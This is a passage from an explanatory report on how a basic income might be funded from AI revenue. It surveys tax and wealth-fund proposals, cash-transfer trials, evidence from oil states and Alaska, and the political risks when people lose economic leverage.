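The tax would also raise far too little at present to fund a basic income. Ten percent of Anthropic's revenue, at the third-quarter rate, would be about $6.7 billion a year, or $27 for each adult citizen. Even that estimate is too high, since some of the revenue comes from other countries and much of it from businesses. Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumption, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. A bank that replaced its accountants with AI apparently wouldn't pay the tax, though a student who pays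 for a chatbot would. The tax would raise very little in an economy where automated companies mainly sold to one another.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in August 2026, would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. A company that used an open model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself. The rate would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care rather than fund cash payments to individuals. U.S. Congress records show that the House referred the bill to committees.

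### Owning a share of the companies

A government that owned part of the AI companies could raise money from them without taxing their profits or tokens. Altman proposed a version of this in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. An "American Equity Fund" would distribute both to every adult citizen. Altman estimated that after a decade of growth, each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year, slightly more than $1,000 a month. The plan could reach that sum because it covered all large companies and all private land, not just the AI industry.

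Altman's recent proposals are smaller. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a national wealth fund, financed partly by AI companies, and for taxes on automated labour (The Next Web, 2026). In July, Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give the government 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give everyone in America a little over $1,000 annually.

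That is about a twelfth of the benchmark payment, even with the fund owning half of the industry. To pay every adult citizen $12,000 at the same 5% rate, the fund would need about $59 trillion. Altman's 5% stakes, if they came from the same companies, would be worth $0.7 trillion and pay about $100 per person a year. The companies would have to become vastly more valuable before either fund could support anyone. AGI might make that happen, but that possibility is a poor reason to expect an income before then.

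Even the $1,000 is uncertain. A company that loses money doesn't normally pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares each year to make its payments. Deciding which companies to include would also be hard. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the bill covers any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, a very large group, and would require these companies to separate their AI business from the rest.

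The bill would give the public some control as well as cash. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt Americans. Individuals would have no shares to vote or sell, whereas Altman's 2021 plan would have given shares to each citizen.

The Trump administration has shown some interest in ownership too. In June 2026, the president told reporters that he liked the idea of making the public "a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance says Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. Pre-distribution means giving people assets early on, so that they share in later growth.

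The 2025 tax act already created a modest version, called Trump Accounts, which gives each American child born from 2025 through 2028 a single deposit of $1,000 in an investment account. The accounts can hold only index funds, which spread the money across many listed companies. Anthropic wants to widen both eligibility and the permitted investments. If a deposit earned 7% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday, which is a useful sum but not an income.

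### The $5,000 dividend and "universal high income"

A much larger payment looked possible for a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. At a party convention in September, Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans won both the House and the Senate. The White House's *Trump Dividend* (2026) presents the money as a share in the country's economic success and doesn't mention AI. The single payment would have equaled five months of the benchmark income.

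Officials never settled who would pay the $1.22 trillion bill. Matthews reports that Trump pointed to economic growth and Vance to tariffs, but tariffs had brought in only about $195 billion in fiscal year 2025, and the Supreme Court later struck some of them down. The payments depended on Republicans keeping control of Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in November. Gioino (2026), in *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress*, adds that two earlier promises, a $5,000 dividend from government savings and $2,000 tariff cheques, never produced payments either.

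At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, Elon Musk predicted a "universal high income" in a world with no shortage of goods or services. He did not name a tax, fund or owner that would turn that output into income for everyone.

This is where the main ideas stood in December 2026:

| Idea | Who would pay | What each person would get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's basic income** | AI companies or investors | Cash, amount unspecified | Proposed in an essay |
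| **Irwin and colleagues' token tax** | AI companies, and probably their customers | Nothing directly | Research proposal |
| **Casar's bill** | Large AI companies | Possibly a publicly funded job | In committee |
| **Sanders's fund** | AI companies' shareholders | About $1,000 a year, with collective ownership | Introduced in the Senate |
| **Altman's 5% stakes** | AI companies' shareholders | A collective stake | Floated in talks |
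| **Trump Accounts** | Taxpayers | $1,000 once, in an account the child owns | Law, for children born 2025–2028 |
| **Trump's dividend** | Never settled | $5,000 once | Condition failed |
| **Musk's high income** | Nobody named | Unspecified | Prediction |

Congress has passed none of the plans to fund an income from AI. The Casar and Sanders bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Still, 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies in an October 2026 survey that Ramzanali cites.

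### People in countries without AI companies

Almost all of these plans would pay only Americans. If a customer service agent in Manila lost her job to an American AI model, she would have no claim on Sanders's fund, and her government couldn't take half the stock of companies based in California.

However, her government could tax the tokens used in the Philippines. Irwin and colleagues consider this a main advantage of their proposal, because a tax on profits goes to the country where the company reports them. But the revenue would depend on how much people in the Philippines spent on AI. If each person in a country spent $10 a year, a 10% tax would raise $1 per person. And if an American bank replaced the agent with software running in Texas, the tokens would be billed in the United States.

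A small country would also have trouble defending the tax. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, and point to the European Union, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

Cost is less of an obstacle to a basic income for the world's poorest people than to one for Americans. A long-running trial in Kenya pays people about 75 cents a day. Paying that to a billion of the world's poorest people would cost about $270 billion a year, less than the $350 billion that Sanders's fund would distribute to Americans. The difficulty is that they can't vote in the countries that have the money. Anthropic says the principles behind its framework are meant to be global, but its recommendations are for the US government.

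### What people do with $1,000 a month

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran the largest American trial of such payments. From late 2020 to late 2023, it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Another 2,000 people got $50 a month for comparison. All were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their household incomes averaged about $30,000.

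The payments reduced work a little. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be employed than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less per week. Excluding the payments, their own income fell by about $1,500 a year. Because their partners also worked less, each dollar of payment reduced the household's other income by about 21 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the quality of their jobs didn't improve.

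Recipients spent about $310 more a month than the comparison group, mostly on food, housing and transport. They had more savings, but also more debt, so their net worth hardly changed.

The health results were disappointing. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Miller, Rhodes and colleagues report that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second. Recipients saw dentists and other health workers more often, but surveys and blood tests found no gain in physical health. Three years may be too short for a healthier life to change a 30-year-old's blood test results.

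Other randomised trials have tested different amounts on different people:

| Trial | Who received money | Payment | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finland, 2017–18** | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for 2 years | About 6 more days of work in a year; higher life satisfaction |
| **Kenya, from 2018** | Whole villages, about 23,000 people in all | About $22.50 a month for 2 or 12 years, or a lump sum | No overall fall in work; more people ran their own businesses |
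| **Baby's First Years, US, from 2018** | 400 mothers on low incomes | $333 a month for the child's first years | No clear effect on children's development at age four |
| **Germany, 2021–24** | 122 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 a month for 3 years | No significant fall in working hours; better mental health and life satisfaction |

The German and American results differ more on wellbeing than on work. The German recipients had moderate incomes and lived alone, while many of the Americans were poor, had children, and went through a pandemic and high inflation during the trial. The German sample is small. A group that campaigns for basic income organised the German trial, although independent economists analysed it. In the Finnish trial, fewer than a third of the people invited to take the wellbeing survey answered it.

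Together, the trials are good evidence that people who get a modest sum will not stop working. They are also evidence that cash alone will not transform their health or their children's development.

### Why a trial can't show what AGI would do

A 35-year-old who gets $1,000 a month for three years receives $36,000. If the payments continued until the age of 80, they would total $540,000. Anyone who gave up a career for the smaller sum would need another job in three years, so a trial of temporary payments will probably understate how much people would cut back on work if the payments were permanent.

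*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared villages in the Kenyan trial two years after payments began, when people promised 2 years of money and people promised 12 had received the same amount. Those with the longer promise had started more businesses. Because they knew more money was coming, they could take a risk or save jointly with neighbours for something large. People's behaviour therefore depends on what they expect to receive as well as on what they have already received.

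Studies of lottery winners also help estimate how a permanent income would affect work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize. At 4% interest, $12,000 a year for 45 years is worth about $250,000 today, so the Swedish figure implies a fall in earnings of about $2,750 a year. That is nearly twice the fall in OpenResearch's trial, but far too little to suggest that most people would quit.

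Even a perfect trial of permanent payments would show only whether people choose to leave work when they have some extra money. If AGI did nearly all the work, people would have no such choice, and the payment would be their whole income. OpenResearch's trial added $1,000 a month to household incomes of about $2,500. If recipients had lost the $2,500 and kept only the $1,000, their household income would have fallen by 71%.

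Paying 245 million people an extra $1,000 a month all at once might also push up rents, especially in cities where builders can't add homes quickly. A trial with a thousand people scattered across two states is too small to have that effect. Donors, foundations or governments funded the trials without raising taxes on the recipients or their neighbours. Under a national scheme, some people would pay more in extra tax than they received, like the two best-paid people in the five-person example, and no trial has measured how such people respond.

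### Purpose and status without a job

Jobs provide more than money. Amodei thinks people's need for meaning, purpose and agency is "ultimately more important" than their need for income, but he is optimistic that they can find these without economically useful work. He points out that people still devote their lives to chess and are admired for it, long after computers became better players.

Unemployment is the most obvious evidence against his optimism. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their only wage. Library borrowing fell by about half, clubs lost members, and men, with nowhere to be, walked more slowly down the street. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, who studied the village in *Marienthal* (1933), had expected people to use their free time. But the villagers were also poor, and some had run out of benefits, so poverty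 may explain much of the decline.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separated the effects of work from the effects of income. The researchers randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh into three groups. For about two months, one group did simple paid work collecting data, another got the same amount of money for doing almost nothing, and the third got neither. Those who worked became noticeably less depressed and stressed, but those who only received the money did not. When the researchers offered the workers another week of work without pay, two thirds accepted.

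That is strong evidence that work can have value of its own, but camp life offers unusually little else to do. The refugees were generally not allowed to hold jobs outside the camps, and many were cut off from the farms, shops and relatives that used to fill their days. People with a comfortable income, freedom to travel and an ordinary social life would have other ways to spend their time.

Retired people come closer to that description, and their experience suggests that status matters a great deal. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but their life satisfaction rose sharply. It didn't rise this way for people who retired from a job. The most likely explanation is that retirement freed unemployed people from failing to do what others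 expected of them.

Losing work might hurt less when everyone loses it. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy when unemployment was higher in their region or when their partner was also out of work. But in the village of Marienthal, people withdrew from each other even though nearly everyone was unemployed. They still thought of themselves as workers waiting for a mill to reopen, however, and nobody has studied a large, well-fed population that had stopped expecting to work.

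Unlike a 20-year-old in such a world, most retirees can also look back on a career or on raising a family, when others depended on them. A young person who had never been needed at work would have to earn respect some other way, through sport, art, friendship, religion or care for others. Some people already live like this and do well, including many who inherit money, though they can usually take a job if they want one.

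Governments could try to share out the remaining work instead of replacing it with cash. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used British survey data to estimate how much paid work people need for their mental health. Moving from no work to eight hours a week or less brought most of the benefit, and working longer added little. If that holds more widely, splitting one full-time job among five people could give each of them much of the mental health benefit of working, although each would earn only a fifth of the wage. A basic income could make up the difference. The scheme would still need enough jobs in which it was worth employing a person for one day a week, and employers would have to train and manage five people instead of one.

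## Would a basic income last if people had no economic leverage?

A government that starts a basic income can also cut it. People whose work nobody needed couldn't resist a cut by striking, and the government wouldn't lose tax revenue if they became poorer. They would have to rely on their votes, the law, or the goodwill of whoever controlled the money.

### Why the payments might shrink

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) doubt that these would be enough for long. In their view, states and companies look after people because people have economic value and because they can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. AGI would remove the first reason. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would gain no revenue from building a school, because the pupils would never earn taxable wages. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but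 nobody with money would gain by paying those teachers.

In their chapter on capital, which Laine first sketched in 2024, Drago and Laine argue that the people in charge would also be hard to replace. At present, an investor who wants a new rocket or drug has to win over talented people, who can refuse, demand a share of the company or leave to start a rival. Some of them end up more powerful than the investor. If AI could do their work, the investor could buy more copies of the AI instead. Drago and Laine therefore expect social mobility to stop and today's distribution of power to freeze. A basic income could keep everyone comfortable in such a society without giving anyone a way to rise.

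A simple example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a ruler collects $100 billion a year from AI companies and spends $10 billion of it on a basic income. While he pays, his position is safe. If he stops, he keeps the extra $10 billion, but people may remove him from power, and then he gets nothing. A purely selfish ruler keeps paying only if the risk of removal is above 10%. In general, he pays as long as

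*r* > *c*

where *r* is the risk he runs by stopping and *c* is the share of his revenue that the payments cost.

Free elections make *r* large, and machines that could watch and police the population would make it small. Growth can reduce *c*. If revenue rose tenfold while the payments stayed the same, *c* would fall from 10% to 1%, and even a slight risk would keep him paying. If the payments grew as fast as the revenue, *c* would stay at 10%, so he would be more likely to stop paying a generous income than a meagre one.

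### Comfortable without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, but have less and less influence over the economy, culture and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get necessities or keep basic freedoms. A basic income should prevent absolute disempowerment, but people who receive one could still be relatively disempowered.

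Relative disempowerment might look like success, with less crime, better public services and continued elections. But politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and few citizens could follow the reasoning. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet these cultures have little influence in the states that surround them.

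Absolute disempowerment could follow even if the payments never stopped. AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. Suppose someone receives $1,000 a month and spends $600 on essentials (rent, food and heating) and $400 on everything else. Demand from AI companies then doubles the price of essentials, while automation cuts the price of everything else by 90%. The same purchases now cost $1,240. If the average household spends only 30% of its budget on essentials, average prices have fallen by a third, and a government that tied the payment strictly to average prices would cut it to $670.

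Kulveit and colleagues also think redistribution could weaken people's political position. When a state stops relying on its citizens' taxes and instead gives them wealth produced by AI, they lose their economic influence over the state, and it gains influence over them. It could, for example, threaten to stop a protester's payments.

People could still stay comfortable indefinitely if whoever had power over them remained generous. Kulveit and colleagues describe how relative disempowerment could become absolute, but they don't estimate how likely that is. They and most other writers on the subject draw their evidence from countries that already get their income from something other than their citizens' work.

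### What oil did to governments

A rentier state gets its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share of government revenue at about 75% in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching for rich countries' budgets to start to resemble those of oil states. The United States, which still relies mainly on taxing labour, is far from that point.

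Many researchers believe that resource wealth harms the countries that have it. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, count many hundreds of books and articles on the subject. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the evidence and found good support for the claims that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, helps start violent conflicts in poor and middle-income countries.

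The main challenge came from the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who compared each country with itself as its resource income changed. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't isolate the effect of oil, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. An early draft, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008), found that reliance on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, which used data going back to 1800. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered a resource curse.

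Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often. The gap became fivefold when Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for counting a country as an oil producer from $100 to $500 of oil per person a year. Many oil states became more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had observed, but the other countries made much more progress.

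Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. During the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Rulers could then use the money to lower taxes and reward their supporters.

This finding complicates proposals to fund a basic income by giving the government a large share of the AI industry. At present, AI companies and their investors get most of the money. A fund under political control would move it to the government, and oil began to hold back democracy when its revenue went to governments. Leaving the money with the companies would do little for people who needed an income, but a government could reduce the danger by passing the money directly to citizens.

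The evidence is also mostly about dictatorships that survive, with less about democracies that collapse. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. This is encouraging for people in democracies like Norway and Canada, but only about an eighth of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Oil has also never replaced a country's officials and soldiers, as AGI might.

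### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Dictators with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Irwin and colleagues are plainly wrong to include Saudi Arabia and Oman, along with Venezuela, among countries where most people live in "abject poverty". *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one man since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

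Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south and needed to win people over. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but don't find it reassuring. They argue that a ruler can go back to repression once the danger has passed, and that AI could help him detect a revolt before it began.

Oman's record counts somewhat against the first point. Child deaths kept falling for decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. The sultan may have feared another revolt, wanted to be admired, or found services hard to withdraw once people expected them. The second point is more serious, because no ruler has yet been able to do without human soldiers, so we don't know whether these motives would be enough if one could.

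The Gulf monarchies also show that citizenship can matter more than economic usefulness in determining who benefits from a state's wealth. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up the large majority of residents and do most of the work, but citizens receive most of the benefits. A construction worker from Nepal is more useful to Qatar's economy than many of the citizens the state supports, but he has no claim on its oil wealth.

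Norway has the best record of managing a windfall. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and helps pay for public services rather than a basic income. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, warns that other countries may struggle to copy it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press, long before it found oil. Norwegians also kept their jobs, and their taxes still provide much of the government's revenue. Norway's example therefore shows that a good democracy can manage a windfall, but not what happens when citizens have no economic leverage.

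### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska has the longest-running payment that resembles a basic income. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and holds about $83 billion. A formula in state law set the amount until 2016, when Alaska faced severe budget shortfalls and Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money, according to *Politicized?* on the conservative news site Must Read Alaska. Legislators have set the amount since then. The formula is still law, but they don't have to follow it, according to the Juneau Empire.

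In 2017, Alaska's dividend formula would have given each resident about $2,350, the largest amount up to then, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). Legislators paid about half of that. In 2025, the formula would have given each resident about $3,900, but legislators paid $1,000, so a family of four received about $11,600 less. After inflation, it was the smallest dividend ever, according to the Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*.

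The legislators had budgetary reasons not to pay the full dividend. NASBO, an association of state budget officers, puts the cost of the full 2025 dividend at $2.58 billion. That is more than half of the $4.93 billion the governor proposed to spend on everything else from the state's unrestricted general fund. Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider the dividend formula unaffordable. They were still arguing about it in 2026, when higher oil prices were expected to bring in extra revenue. News From The States (2026) reports that Republicans in the House minority wanted to put money towards a full dividend, while the majority coalition preferred to spend it on public services.

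But the state had other ways to raise money. Alaska hasn't had an income tax since 1980, and bringing one back would have cost well-paid residents the most. Cutting the dividend took the same amount from everyone, so the poorest lost the largest share of their income.

Elections have made a visible difference:

| Year | State election? | Dividend per person |
|---|---|---|
| **2022** | Yes | $3,284, including energy relief |
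| **2023** | No | $1,312 |
| **2024** | Yes | $1,702 |
| **2025** | No | $1,000 |
| **2026** | Yes | $1,200, including $200 of energy relief |

(The amounts for 2022 and 2023 come from the Juneau Empire, as does the Juneau Empire figure for 2024. The latest is from the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).)

Oil prices and the state's budget also affect these amounts, and the series covers only five years, but the pattern suggests that legislators pay more shortly before elections. The state has not abolished the dividend, but its size depends on each year's politics.

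Alaska's dividend shows that a popular payment can lose most of its value even when the people receiving it have plenty of economic leverage, because legislators always have other uses for the money. Alaskans had jobs, paid local taxes and could move to another state throughout this period, so their dividend can't show what would happen to people without that leverage. The cut meant a smaller holiday or a delayed car repair for most Alaskans, but a similar cut would be a disaster for people with no other income.

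### How people won the vote

If votes are the main protection left, it matters why people have them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) relies on a theory that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson published in 2000. According to the theory, the rich in nineteenth-century Europe feared revolution. They could have offered the poor money, but the poor had no reason to believe that the payments would continue once the threat of revolution had passed. So the rich extended the vote, which gave the poor a way to defend their gains later.

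Carvalho adds that unrest stopped production, and that employers needed healthy, educated workers. He fears that AI would weaken both pressures, because machines could replace strikers and surveillance could deter protesters. He cites some evidence that surveillance is already having this effect. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped suppress it.

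Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also offers some hope, because it explains why a vote is worth more than a promised payment. That explanation holds only if the vote outlasts the threat that produced it, and the theory doesn't imply that people would keep a meaningful vote if taking it away became easy and safe.

Military need offers another explanation. Drago and Laine point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that bronze was so scarce in the ancient world that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantries, and power spread more widely. The idea also fits Britain in 1918, when Parliament extended the vote to almost all men over 21 after millions had served in the First World War. It fits less well with Parliament's decision to give the vote only to women over 30, which left out many of the young women who had made artillery shells. New Zealand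 had already given women the vote in 1893, without a war or a revolution.

Other economists think competition among the powerful mattered more. Lizzeri and Persico, whom Carvalho also cites, argue that part of the British elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to win support with public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few. Political parties also had reason to enfranchise people they expected to vote for them. Such rivalry could survive AGI, since two AI companies, or two parties with different donors, might each seek ordinary voters' support against the other. The rivalry would end if one group controlled everything, so on this view the concentration of power is a greater danger than the loss of work.

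Needing people's labour can also be a reason to deny them their rights. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, whose owners used violence to stop them from leaving. Black men gained the vote after the Civil War. Southern states later took it back in practice through poll taxes, literacy tests and terror, although landowners still needed Black men's labour and the Constitution still guaranteed their right to vote. In Louisiana, registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

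Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work or can find allies, so work and political power are less closely linked than Drago and Laine suggest. Laws may also fail to protect people if nobody with power is willing to enforce them.

### Pensioners and disabled people

Millions of people already live on public money without working, and governments rarely abandon them. In the United States, the average retired worker received about $2,070 a month from Social Security in 2026. Congress could legally reduce this, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that paying into the system doesn't give workers a property right to the benefits. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but it phased in the change over decades and spared people who had already retired. Older people vote in large numbers, and few politicians want to anger them.

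Pensioners are a minority of voters, but if AGI did nearly all the work, almost every voter would depend on a basic income. A party that promised to cut it would have trouble winning any free election.

Pensioners also have protections that these voters would lack. Workers have parents to support and expect to grow old themselves. They also pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the police, so a government that stopped paying pensions would need the cooperation of pensioners' own children. If machines did the work of running and policing the country, a government could ignore an election result with much less risk.

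Pensioners can also say they paid in. Americans who are old or disabled and have little income can receive Supplemental Security Income, which doesn't require a work history. In 2026 it paid a single person at most $994 a month, less than half the average pension. People generally can't qualify if they have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit Congress hasn't raised since 1989. The programmes serve different purposes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that voters are more generous to people they think have earned their support.

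The first people to live on a basic income could make a similar claim. They would have worked and paid taxes, and AI companies would have trained their models on what they wrote. Their grandchildren would have made no such contributions, so support for them would depend on whether people had come to see the income as a right of citizenship, as most now see a child's schooling.

The best evidence that people without economic leverage can receive lasting support is the treatment of disabled people who have never been able to work. Many countries support them for life, mainly because other people think it is right. This support varies greatly between countries and can be meagre, but the compassion behind it is not economic interest in disguise. It is unclear whether compassion would be enough if almost everyone needed support and only a few people could afford to provide it.

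### If support cost almost nothing

Supporting everyone might cost a very rich economy so little that nobody would bother to stop. Scott Alexander defends a playful version of this view in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to end up owning everything, and that ordinary people would be fine even if they did. In his worst case, Dario Amodei's pledge to give away 10% of his wealth still leaves the reader with a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

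The arithmetic supports his argument. At 18% growth a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the American economy would be 100 times its present size in about 28 years. If its owners then gave away 1% of their income, the gift would equal today's GDP. That would be nearly $100,000 a year for every American, or about $4,000 for everyone alive.

Drago and Laine reply that competition between countries could discourage even cheap generosity, because a country that taxes AI to support its people might fall behind one that doesn't. How far behind depends on the cost. Suppose a country that reinvests everything grows by 18% a year, and that growth falls in proportion to the share it spends on people instead. A country that spends 1% ends up 3% smaller than its rival after 20 years. A country that spends 9%, the gross cost of paying every adult citizen $12,000 a year today, ends up 24%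 smaller. A 3% gap would hardly matter, but a 24% gap might matter in a military contest. Competition is therefore a weak argument against a basic minimum, though a stronger one against letting people share fully in growth.

But a low cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. The United States could afford to pay a billion of the world's poorest people what the Kenyan trial provides, but it has never done so. Some Americans give generously to people abroad, and their government has spent large sums on foreign aid, but the recipients can't compel either to give. If AGI left most Americans in a similar position, its owners might be just as selective about whom they help.

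### If everyone owned a share

People who owned part of the AI economy would have property as well as the promise of a basic income. A government that took away ordinary people's shares would also frighten large investors, who might fear losing their own, so small owners could have powerful allies.

Ownership can become concentrated again, though. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply because they needed cash or didn't know what they were worth, and a small number of businessmen ended up owning the best companies. A rule against selling the shares would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop small owners from falling behind larger ones.

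Suppose two people start with equal shares that earn 18% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other lives on half of the returns and reinvests the rest. After 10 years, the second person owns 31% of their combined wealth, and after 30 years about 8%. That person is 13 times richer than at the start but has much less influence. Spreading ownership would therefore protect people well against absolute disempowerment, but less well against relative disempowerment.

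Existing wealth may not keep its value either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology is changing fast. England's landed aristocrats held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost their dominance to entrepreneurs. This counts against Laine's prediction that today's rich would keep their position permanently, but it also means that people could lose out if everything they own is in assets that AI makes less important, as industry did with farmland. A fund that held shares across the whole economy and kept buying into new companies would reduce this risk.

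### Keeping people useful for longer

Drago and Laine don't think laws alone can protect people, so they first aim to delay the loss of leverage. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they summarise their programme as "avert, diffuse, democratize". They would avert catastrophes by building defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control, because a disaster might persuade governments to put all advanced AI under one authority. They would diffuse AI by favouring tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them, and by supporting open models and cheap computers that people can run themselves. They would democratise institutions by reforming campaign finance, fighting corruption and speeding up courts and legislatures.

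They admit that making workers more productive can't help forever. The time available has also shrunk. In April 2025, they estimated that AI was almost seven years away from 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, public models would reach month-long software tasks in less than a year, though with only 50% reliability.

In the longer run, Drago and Laine want each person to have AI agents that know their tastes and judgement and earn money for them. The state would tax this income, so it would still have a reason to care how people were doing. But if anyone could rent an equally good agent, competition would push its earnings down towards the cost of running it. People would make money only if their own judgement added something, or if they owned scarce compute or data.

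Kulveit and colleagues list similar measures, including taxes on AI revenue, required human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and states will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

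### Making the payments hard to revoke

A basic income could still be much better protected than Alaska's dividend. Each of these measures would block a different way of taking it away:

| Protection | What it would prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic payment, with no yearly vote** | Cuts made quietly to balance a budget | A majority could change the law |
| **A constitutional right that anyone can enforce in court** | Cuts by an ordinary majority | Officials could ignore the courts |
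| **An amount tied to the cost of necessities and to national output** | Erosion by rising rents, or by growth that leaves people behind | The government could manipulate the figures |
| **Shares that people own and vote but can't sell** | Dependence on a single political fund | New companies could outgrow the old ones |
| **People in the police, army and election offices, with a duty to refuse illegal orders** | A government that ignores voters and judges | Rivals that automate might become stronger |

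The first four depend on the last. A right to an income is worth little if the government can defy the courts without anyone's help. Human officials don't always refuse to help it do so, as the history of the American South shows, but a government that needs thousands of them has to worry that some will refuse.

Drago and Laine themselves suggest that governments prepare two of the legal protections: a public fund that must pay out a set percentage to citizens, and constitutional rules that oblige the state to meet basic needs. Alaska's experience suggests that the payment itself should be in the constitution. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to protect the principal of the state's fund, but the dividend came later and was set up by ordinary law. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court confirmed that legislators have to approve the money each year and that the governor can veto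 it.

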